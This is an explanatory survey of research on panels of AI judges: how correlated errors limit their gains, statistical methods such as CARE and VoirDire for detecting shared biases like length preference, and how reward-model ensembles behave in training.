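Weighted voting usually assumes that judges' errors are independent, as does Dawid and Skene's model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan) warns that both methods can give wrong answers with high confidence when the errors are dependent.

### When different judges help

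The least varied panel is one judge asked several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model chose the better of two answers 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five votes. A panel of different models can improve more, but only under certain conditions.

Averaging judges cancels a bias when their preferences run in opposite directions and balance out. If some judges merely have a weaker preference, averaging only reduces the bias. For example, averaging a judge with a length preference of +0.5 and one with +0.1 gives +0.3, while replacing the second judge with one at −0.5 gives zero. Choosing judges from different companies may not help, since they may all prefer long answers.

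The judges' errors also need a low average correlation, and a panel that scores higher on diversity can have a higher average correlation. Li and colleagues give an example with two panels of four equally accurate judges. The first consists of two pairs of identical judges, and the pairs are independent of each other. In the second, the errors of any two judges correlate at 0.5. The second panel scores higher on a common measure of diversity because no two of its members are alike. But the average correlation is only 0.33 in the first panel, so it is equivalent to 2 independent judges, while the second is equivalent to 1.6.

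The judges should also be similarly accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and all three are independent, their majority is right only 79% of the time. The majority would beat the best judge alone only if the two weaker judges were each right more than 75% of the time.

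A similar limit applies to scores. Averaging a judge's scores with those of a second, independent judge reduces the error only if the second judge's error variance is less than three times the first's. If their errors correlate at 0.4, the limit falls to about 1.9 times. The more strongly their errors correlate, the more accurate the second judge must be for averaging to help.

A slightly weaker judge can improve a panel if it makes different mistakes from the other members. Li and colleagues built panels of five and seven from a pool of 32 models, starting with the most accurate ones, and then replaced up to two members. The models they removed ranked among the top six but made many of the same mistakes as the others. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. On all four datasets, the new panels had more varied errors and were more accurate, though only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.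 The researchers needed human labels to find these swaps.

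## How independent are the errors of real AI judges?

AI judges' errors overlap heavily. In the most detailed studies, panels of nine or even 32 models provide about as much evidence as two independent judges would. Mixing models from different companies reduces the overlap only a little. Some panels still do better than their best member, but others with the same overlap do worse.

### The original case for juries

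The hope that several small judges could replace one large one goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries*. In that 2024 paper, researchers at the AI company Cohere compared a panel of three small models with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. The table shows how well they agreed with human verdicts on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa.

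| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at less than a seventh of the cost. Its ranking of models was also closer than any single judge's to the human voters' ranking on Chatbot Arena, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for its best member.

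GPT-4 was a weak baseline, however. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of its gap with the panel. Compared with its best member, the panel scored 0.014 higher on one dataset, 0.004 higher on another and 0.006 lower on the third. These differences are too small to show that pooling made the verdicts much more accurate.

The panel had a clearer advantage in how little its error varied across the evaluated models. On harder HotpotQA questions, the gap between a judge's score for a model and the human score had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. This makes sense if each judge favours models from its own family, because combining judges from different families dilutes that bias.

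### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured how much the members of a larger panel duplicate one another. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In the first two, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two explanations fits a story better. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and their most common label counted as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two answers, and the correct choice was fixed in advance.

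| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the majority vote was 0.2 points more accurate than the best judge, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other three datasets, the majority vote was less accurate than the best judge.

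On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one item that all nine got wrong. The judges all chose the same label for 319 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong label.

Some of the shared errors leaned in the same direction. On about half of the 51 items that all the judges got wrong, the judges mostly saw a contradiction where people saw none, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the dataset.

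Adding more judges like these would help little. Panels of five were worth 1.96 independent judges on average, all nine were worth 2.18, and the formula gives a limit of about 2.6. Kohli also found that removing any one of six judges from the panel of nine made the majority vote more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the vote's accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Where the prediction of 94% comes from

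To predict how independent judges would perform, Kohli estimated how often each judge gives each label for items with a given correct label. A simulation then drew each judge's vote separately from these probabilities and took the majority, 10,000 times for each item. The simulated judges make the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, at the same rates, but not on the same items.

Shared difficulty, as people experience it, accounts for little of the overlap in judges' errors. Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, and estimated each judge's probabilities separately for each group. This explained only 7% of the 22-point gap between the prediction and the real panel, and using ten groups explained 13.5%. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves the effect of difficulty, the average correlation fell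 from 0.39 to 0.06.

But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what AI judges find hard, because a pair of sentences that is easy for people may mislead language models. If Kohli could have grouped items by how misleading they are to AI, the simulation would probably have come much closer to the real result. The 94% therefore describes a hypothetical panel whose members are as accurate as these nine but fail on different items. A better way of counting the same nine judges' votes could not be expected to reach that score.

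This is largely why the more elaborate voting rules that Kohli tried helped so little. Neither Dawid and Skene's model nor weighting by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. On the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, no rule that chooses among the judges' labels can find the right one. On many others, a rule would have to choose the label given by a small minority of judges, and neither method has much basis for doing that when most judges share the mistake.

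### Repeated votes and rubric scores

Errors overlap most among repeated votes by one judge. Yang and colleagues collected such votes on LLMBar, with the temperature high enough for a judge's verdicts to vary. Errors in votes by the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to barely more than one independent vote. For MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, making five votes equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes.

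Yang and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting the accuracy of a majority vote. The first assumed that the votes were independent, and was typically off by 7.8 percentage points. The second assumed that a judge's chance of being right varies between questions, by an amount set by the measured correlation, and was typically off by only 0.8 points. The second method had an advantage because it estimated the correlation from the same votes it was tested on, but its success supports the simple picture that a judge gets most questions consistently right or consistently wrong. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independence would predict.

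Judges built on different principles can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasons. They took Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded scales and checked how three ordinary language models had scored the same cases. The language models gave exactly the same wrong score as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts.

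If all the judges were too strict, they would often give the same wrong score anyway. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated how often each language model gave that score to other answers with the same criterion and human score. This gave an expected rate of 50.3%, far below the 96.0% they observed. For the Decider's most confident errors, the observed rate was 86.5% and the expected rate was 47.9%. When they counted all of Jev's errors, not just the confident ones, the observed rate exceeded the expected rate by 9 to 34 percentage points across the seven graded datasets.

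Taking the median score of several judges never did significantly better than using the most accurate one. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't determine why the judges err alike. One possible cause is training data, since the Decider's developers used a GPT-5.6 model to label some of its training examples. Another is that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' rubrics didn't mention. In that case, a better rubric might remove some of the shared error.

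### Errors across more than 350 models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards and found a similar overlap when models answer multiple-choice questions themselves. Among 71 models on Helm, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

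The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. Part of the trend could come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors.

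Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors distort judging. They used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. The judge underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever its own answers were wrong.

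### Is the comparison fair to panels?

Kohli compares the panel with its best member, but nobody can identify that member without correct labels. On MNLI, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel improved on a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. The best judge also changes from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI, but on MNLI it was right 68.3% of the time, less often than the panel. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best at judging whether a summary is faithful to its source, but one of the weakest at judging whether it is complete.

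A panel is therefore sensible for someone without labels, because it protects them from picking a poor judge. Someone with labels for the task can test each judge separately, and may find that the best one is cheaper and more accurate than the panel.

A second objection is that the human majority may not be right. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong came from the most disputed third. On those 51 items, an average of 35% of people gave the same answer as the panel, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. Among Jev's most confident errors, 72 had scores from several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of them.

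Unreliable labels also make judges look more alike than they are. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on the same item. Li and colleagues showed this with a panel of 32 newer models by keeping the judges' answers the same and changing the number of human labels behind the reference. The panel's effective size on MNLI, calculated from how varied the judges' errors were, was 4.2 with 100 labels per item but 3.4 with five.

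However, disputed labels can't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. On RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a vote, they were equivalent to 2.0.

Li and colleagues also tried a reference that treats human disagreement as information. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, an ideal panel would split its votes the same way. The 32 judges estimated that split as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the dataset, and an unlimited number of similar judges would match at most about 4 people. On a set of online comments rated by people for toxicity, a different panel of 32 matched only 1.5 people. By Kohli's measure, the newer judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on the three main datasets, so newer models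 have not made panels noticeably more independent.

Panels of people are also normally worth fewer independent raters than they contain. Kohli estimated that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing labels at random from the 100 available for each item, so the simulated people could not influence one another and could resemble one another only in finding the same items difficult. Even so, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. At those correlations, nine people would be worth 3.9 to 5.5 independent ones, and it is fairer to compare the nine AI judges' 2.2 to 2.5 with that range than with nine.

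### Which differences between judges matter?

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of different models with different prompts. At Amazon, they had seven models from seven companies check whether the text of 12,726 product listings supported a stated detail, such as a laptop stand's colour. Each model used three substantially different prompts, making 21 judges. The table combines their results with those of Yang and colleagues and of Kohli.

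| How the two judges differ | Task | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, asked again | Choosing the better answer (LLMBar) | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Same model, different prompt | Checking product details | 0.53 |
| Different models from one company | Comparing sentences (MNLI) | 0.44 |
| Models from different companies | Comparing sentences (MNLI) | 0.39 |
| Models from different companies | Checking product details | 0.34 |

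The tasks differ, so only comparisons within a task are reliable. For product details, changing the model lowered the correlation much more than changing the prompt did. With three judges in each case, three models with one prompt were right 91.8% of the time, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time. Adding two more prompts to the panel of seven models still raised its accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%.

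Choosing judges from different companies made less difference in Kohli's panel. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation between errors was 0.60, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16. The most accurate judges also tended to fail on the same hard items. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 independent judges, less than the average of 2.09 for panels of seven.

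The effect of a shared company seems to depend on the pool of models. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy will give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7 and a shared architecture adds 8. Models of similar size also made more similar errors.

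This helps explain why Li and colleagues could improve panels by replacing some of the strongest judges with weaker ones. By their measure of how varied the errors were, their method increased the panels' effective size by 25% to 56%. But they chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items might be smaller.

Small changes to the prompt or temperature barely affect how independent the judges are. Kohli reworded the instructions for all nine judges, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature, and each time the panel was still worth about 2.2 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason in writing first raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%, perhaps because similar reasoning led them to similar mistakes. Kohli made the same change for every judge, whereas Li and colleagues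 reordered the answer options for one judge at a time. Reordering changed some of that judge's answers, but it nearly always reduced the overlap with the other judges less than random changes at the same rate would have.

Mixing families can still help balance favouritism. When Awuni and colleagues measured family preference with a four-family panel, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of paired-comparison outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

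### Panels that beat their best member

The 21 judges of product details were 95.2% accurate as a panel, compared with 92.1% for the best judge alone. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

Part of this lead is circular, because the panel helped decide which labels counted as correct. Another AI system had generated a label for each product, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label if the panel's majority agreed with it. This settled 89% of the cases, and an expert decided the rest. An expert also reviewed 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12. From this check, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong, so the panel's real accuracy is about 93%. The panel would lose its lead only if the best judge had been right in most of the cases where the panel and the generated label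 were both wrong.

Unanimous verdicts also seem more reliable here than in Kohli's study, where 9% of them were wrong. The expert checked 100 accepted labels on which all 21 judges had agreed and found no mistakes, although with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Kohli's panel had almost the same error correlation on SNLI (0.35) but was 6.5 points less accurate than its best member. We therefore can't predict from the effective number of judges alone whether a panel will beat its best member. That also depends on how much more accurate the best judge is than the others, and on how many of the errors fall on items that most judges get wrong.

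Pooling may add almost nothing when the judges are already the strongest available. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten panels of three from its five best small language models. The most accurate panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Letting judges debate was worse, and every combination was less accurate than its stronger members alone.

Pooling models may help more with grading exams than with choosing between a few labels. *GPBam*, the benchmark of German law exams, cites an earlier study that pooled three models to grade German exam scripts. When the models had the full grading context, pooling raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 in kappa over the best of the three.

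The weights can also change from one answer to the next. *Who Judges the Judge?* describes a system that predicts which judges to trust on each input, then selects and weights them. On one task, a plain average of all the judges scored 0.58, below the best single judge's 0.63, while fixed weights from a regression scored 0.65. Choosing judges separately for each input did better than all three.

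## Can a statistical model detect a bias that every judge shares?

A statistical model can sometimes detect a shared influence on the judges' scores besides quality, as long as that influence affects some judges more than others. But the scores alone don't show which shared influence is quality. To identify it, an analyst needs an extra assumption or evidence from outside the panel.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to detect a shared bias, though it relies mainly on an assumption. It proposes a way of combining scores that estimates the judges' shared errors instead of ignoring them. This is worth trying because the voting rules Kohli tested recovered little of the accuracy that panels lose to correlated errors.

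### How CARE works

CARE assumes that each judge responds to an answer's quality and to one or more confounders, which are other influences that reach several judges, such as length or style. With length as the only confounder, the model is roughly:

judge's score = response to quality × quality + response to length × length + judge's own error

Some judges may also have direct links, for example because they are versions of the same model. CARE's simpler variant, CARE-SVD, has four steps:

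1. Calculate the covariance between every pair of judges' scores and invert the resulting matrix. The inverse shows which judges still vary together once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. Split the inverse into two parts, S − L. S holds the direct links and is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. L holds the effects of the common factors and has low rank, meaning that a few numbers per judge are enough to reconstruct it.
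3. Break L into separate factors, each with a weight for every judge.
4. Call the strongest factor "quality", and use its weights to combine the scores.

For the second step, the software looks for the S and L that minimise:

½‖inverse − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖\*)

The first term measures how badly the two parts fit the data. ‖S‖₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the entries in S, so penalising it pushes weak links to zero. ‖L‖\* adds up the strengths of the factors in L, so penalising it keeps the number of factors small. The settings γ and τ control how strong the penalties are.

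The other variant, CARE-Tensor, assumes that quality and the confounder each have two levels, which gives four kinds of answer, such as good and long or bad and short. It uses S to sort the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them, then averages the products of scores from all three groups. These three-way averages contain information that covariances lack, and the software uses them to estimate the typical scores for each kind of answer. By default, it then uses the strongest factor in L to identify which two kinds are good.

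### When the factors can be identified

The split into S and L works only if direct links are few and the common factors reach many judges. Otherwise, the same pattern could belong to either part. Even a perfect split isn't enough, because different sets of factors can produce the same L. Zhao and colleagues prove that L determines the factors if three further conditions hold:

- The factors have no direct links with one another.
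- The factors differ in strength.
- The judges' weights on any two factors are orthogonal. This means that if we multiply each judge's weight on one factor by its weight on the other, the products add up to zero.

The last condition is a serious obstacle. If every judge rewards both quality and length, all the products are positive, so they can't add up to zero. The condition could hold if each judge responded to only one factor, or if some judges rewarded length and others penalised it. Zhao and colleagues also prove that small departures from orthogonality cause only small errors if the factors differ clearly in strength.

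These conditions let the analyst detect and separate two common factors, but the analyst can't tell which one is quality until the fourth step.

### Results on 12 datasets

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 small open-weight models. The judges gave scores on six of the 12 datasets. The table shows the average distance between the combined score and the reference score.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Plain average | CARE-SVD | Change from plain average |
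|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 31.15 | 33.66 | 27.63 | −18% |
| FeedbackQA (answers to questions) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 | −12% |
| Review-5K (research papers) | 2.61 | 2.27 | 1.96 | −14% |
| Summarize from Feedback (summaries) | 1.42 | 1.39 | 1.33 | −5% |
| UltraFeedback (chatbot answers) | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.62 | −9% |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.69 | −33% |

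The paper's headline error reduction of up to 26.8% compares CARE with a majority vote on UltraFeedback. Compared with a plain average, the reduction on that dataset is 9%. The UltraFeedback reference scores come partly from GPT-4, so they may contain some of the same biases as the panel.

On the other six datasets, the judges classified comments or chose between two answers. This table shows how often the combined verdict was correct.

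| Dataset | Plain average | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (better answer) | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | 69.0% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better (better answer) | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer (safer answer) | 71.7% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (preferred answer) | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize from Feedback (better summary) | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

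CARE-Tensor beat the plain average on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD did worse than the average on three and was only slightly better than chance on SHP. Shin and Sala, who both worked on CARE, later tested the two variants on 12 partly different datasets (*VoirDire*, 2026). CARE-SVD did worse than the plain average on HelpSteer2 and RewardBench 2, and both variants did worse than the average on MT-Bench.

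Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset and used its labels to choose CARE's penalty settings. A plain average has no settings to tune, so part of CARE's advantage may come from those labels. Overall, the results suggest that modelling shared errors often helps, but someone without labels would struggle to know when it has made matters worse.

### When the strongest factor is not quality

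Zhao and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that quality usually causes the strongest shared variation, while confounders are weaker or affect fewer judges. They checked this on the six scoring datasets by treating each factor in turn as quality. The first factor always gave the lowest error. However, two of the datasets had no sizeable second factor for comparison, and they didn't check the datasets where CARE-SVD had done worse than a plain average.

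In another test, they added two human annotators and two simple programs to a panel of ten AI judges. One program scored answers by length and the other by the presence of certain words. On the first factor, CARE-SVD gave each human a weight of 0.34 and the length program only 0.10. On the second, the length program had a weight of 0.74, while most of the other judges had weights close to zero. CARE could separate length from quality here because few judges responded strongly to length.

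Now suppose every judge responds more to length than to quality. An invented panel has ten judges of two types, and the table shows how much their scores rise when quality or length rises by one standard deviation.

| Judges | Response to quality | Response to length |
|---|---|---|
| Five of type 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Five of type 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Quality and length are unrelated in these answers, and each judge's own error has a variance of 0.15. Every judge's scores then have a variance of 1, since 0.2² + 0.9² + 0.15 = 1 and 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.15 = 1. The correlations between judges are:

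same type: 0.2² + 0.9² = 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.85

different types: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.75

If CARE splits the inverse perfectly, L contains two factors. The stronger one (strength 6.5) weights all ten judges equally, and the weaker one (strength 5.1) is the difference between the two types.

| Factor | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger: average of all ten judges | 0.44 | 0.89 |
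| Weaker: type 2 average minus type 1 average | 0.78 | −0.39 |

The rule picks the stronger factor, which mostly measures length, and discards the one closer to quality. Both factors mix length and quality because this panel violates the orthogonality condition, as would any panel whose judges all reward both.

The mistake would change verdicts. Suppose one answer is one standard deviation better than average and one standard deviation shorter, and another is one standard deviation worse and one standard deviation longer. The first answer's expected score is −0.7 from type 1 judges and −0.1 from type 2 judges, and the second's is +0.7 and +0.1. All ten judges tend to prefer the worse answer, and the factor that CARE labels as quality also ranks it higher.

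We can't detect the error from the scores. If we swapped the judges' responses to quality and length, so that quality moved their scores by 0.9 and 0.7 and length by 0.2 and 0.6, every correlation between judges would stay the same, but the rule would be right. Shin and Sala prove the general result for a model with two common factors.

Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the factor with the most evenly balanced weights when the strongest factor may not be quality. In this example, this rule would also pick length, because the weights on the stronger factor are all equal. They also propose correcting for overlapping factors by subtracting the weaker factors from the strongest. The correction still gives every judge here a positive weight, and any average with positive weights follows length more than quality.

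The CARE simulations include a case like this one. As a confounder came to dominate the covariances, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell to about chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but it had been given outside evidence, namely the correct grouping of the judges and a small labelled sample to identify which component was quality.

A simple precaution is to compare the chosen factor with easily measured features, such as length. Zhao and colleagues do this for the factors they treat as confounders, one of which had a correlation of 0.49 with length on Review-5K. In the invented panel, the "quality" factor would have a correlation of 0.89 with length. That would be a warning but not proof of bias, because longer answers can be better.

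### How AI panels compare with human panels

Two studies show how far a scale built from AI ratings can differ from one built from human ratings. In Cong and colleagues' study of news summaries, the AI and human estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37.

Random error explains little of the gap. If both panels measured the same thing, we would expect a correlation of about √(0.948 × 0.859), or 0.90, given their separation reliabilities.

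Different cases were also hard for different panels. Cong and colleagues called a case hard if the distance between its scores and the Rasch model's predictions was above the panel's median.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is harder for AI judges because it requires checking facts against the source, while human raters may apply more varied standards to coherence. Comparing only the seven largest models with the three experts brought the quality estimates closer together, but the rank correlation between the two groups' case difficulty was still only 0.09. Some of this mismatch could be noise, since each case had few human scores, but noise would not easily explain why the panels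 differed in opposite directions on consistency and coherence.

This measure of difficulty can't find every shared error, because a summary that all the AI judges overrated by the same amount on every criterion would look easy.

Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale of hatefulness from nine AI raters' judgments of 5,990 comments and compared it with a scale based on human ratings. The two scales ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the AI scale, which is consistent with the models' tendency not to agree with the most serious descriptions. About 88% of each group agreed that one comment about violence against disabled people called for violence, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models agreed that it called for mass killing.

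Agreement among the models was little help in detecting this. On a smaller set of comments, the models agreed with one another more than the human raters did on nine of the ten questions. An analyst can find the disordered categories described earlier in the AI ratings alone, but can see that the severe questions moved only by comparing the AI scale with the human one. Even that comparison doesn't show which scale was right.

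### What outside evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence can help identify a shared bias. Each supplies something that the panel's scores lack, and each has its own weakness.

| Evidence | How it can reveal a shared bias | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | The judges' errors follow a feature such as length | The anchors may contain the same bias |
| Edited answers | Scores change when an edit leaves quality the same | The edit may change quality, or miss the bias |
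| Checkable outcomes | The judges favour answers that turn out to be wrong | Many qualities have no objective check |
| Judges of a different kind | The two kinds disagree in a consistent way | Either kind could be wrong |

**Anchors** are the most direct evidence, but they are only as good as their source. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, asks whether an analyst can estimate how much of the judges' shared error the anchors contain. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the shared error has a variance of 0.8. Two sets of anchor scores contain a quarter and a half of that error. The covariances are then:

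- between two judges: 1 + 0.8 = 1.8
- between a judge and the first set: 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.2
- between a judge and the second set: 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4
- between the two sets: 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.1

An analyst who trusted the first set completely would estimate the variance of quality as 1.2, crediting some of the shared error as quality. Sunkavalli's formula uses both sets and recovers the correct value:

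(1.8 × 1.1 − 1.2 × 1.4) / (1.8 + 1.1 − 1.2 − 1.4) = 0.3 / 0.3 = 1

The formula assumes that there is only one shared error and that all the judges respond equally to it and to quality. If a bias is equally strong in the judges and in both sets of anchors, the formula counts it as quality. Sunkavalli tested the assumptions on three human raters of stories and on six AI judges, and both panels failed the test. For the AI panel, Sunkavalli built anchors whose errors were meant to have correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the shared error. The formula gave 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The method is therefore useful as a warning about anchors, but it hasn't yet worked on a real panel.

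Editing the answers addresses the ambiguity in the invented panel. If we made answers one standard deviation longer without changing their quality, type 1 judges' scores would rise by 0.9 and type 2 judges' by 0.7. We could then cancel the effect of length by multiplying the type 2 average by 9 and subtracting 7 times the type 1 average, since 9 × 0.7 − 7 × 0.9 = 0. The result has a correlation of 0.90 with quality, compared with 0.44 for the plain average.

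Shin and Sala's method, VoirDire, automates this idea. The judges score original and edited answers, and the software reduces the influence of score patterns that respond strongly to the edits. With 32 pairs for each kind of edit, VoirDire beat every other method tested, including CARE, on 11 of 12 datasets. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, it reduced the average error by 7.4% on scoring tasks and raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on the other tasks. Shin and Sala used labelled examples to choose the edits and settings, so the gains don't come from the edits alone.

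The edits don't have to match a bias exactly. Calibrating on one kind of decorative formatting kept 72% to 81% of the benefit when the judges faced another kind. But a bias unrelated to any of the edits would remain.

**Checkable outcomes** include the results of tests that run code and answer keys for mathematics. Sunkavalli's six AI judges scored 499 answers to mathematics and science questions, each known to be right or wrong. Because the correct verdicts were known, an analyst could directly measure how the judges' responses to correctness differed, and they ranged from 0.32 to 0.87. An analyst can also use such data to compare long and short answers that are equally correct, although they may still differ in clarity.

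Zhao and colleagues tested answers that were wrong by design and contained phrases or punctuation known to fool AI judges. A majority vote accepted between 44% and 67% of them, depending on the trick, while CARE-Tensor accepted between 0% and 50%. But the test included no correct answers, so it couldn't measure how often either method wrongly rejects them, and a method that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

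Judges of a different kind could be people, programs or models trained on different data. Psychologists have used a similar approach since 1959, when Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods. If two methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between results from a single method. People and AI judges can still share a weakness, such as a preference for long essays.

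Suppose we add a judge to the invented panel that ignores length and whose scores correlate at 0.9 with quality. Its scores would correlate at only 0.18 with those of type 1 judges and 0.54 with those of type 2 judges, while the original judges' scores correlate at 0.75 or more with one another. The new judge may therefore look like the worst one on the panel, as in the earlier example of the judge that caught false dates.

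## What changes when the raters are reward models and a system is trained on their scores?

Most reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so their severity has no meaning until someone sets a pass mark. The spread of their scores does matter, because a model whose scores vary more has more influence on an average. Training a system on their scores also makes shared errors more harmful, because the system keeps moving toward answers that all of its reward models overrate.

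### Why severity disappears

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt doesn't change how well it fits its training data, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences. The constant can be different for each prompt. If one reward model scores every answer to a cooking question between 4 and 6, and another scores the same answers between −6 and −4, the lower scores don't show that the second model is stricter.

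These constants also have no effect in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method. The system writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers with a positive result become more likely. Any constant the reward model adds to every answer's reward for a prompt is also in the average, so the subtraction removes it.

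The constants can still matter when developers combine several reward models into a panel, which they usually call an ensemble. Suppose model 1 gives answer A a 3 and answer B a 0, while model 2 gives A a 0 and B a 1. The table shows the effect of adding 10 to both of model 2's scores or subtracting 10 from both.

| Change to model 2's scores | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Mean for A | Mean for B |
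|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 3 | 0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| −10 | −10 | −9 | −3.5 | −4.5 |

The mean favours A by one point in both cases. The minimum favours A in the first case and B in the second, because it always comes from the model with the lower constant. The median has a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero, which gives the models a similar zero point. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", don't need this adjustment.

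Severity becomes meaningful again when a developer compares scores with a fixed number, for example by keeping only answers that score above 2.

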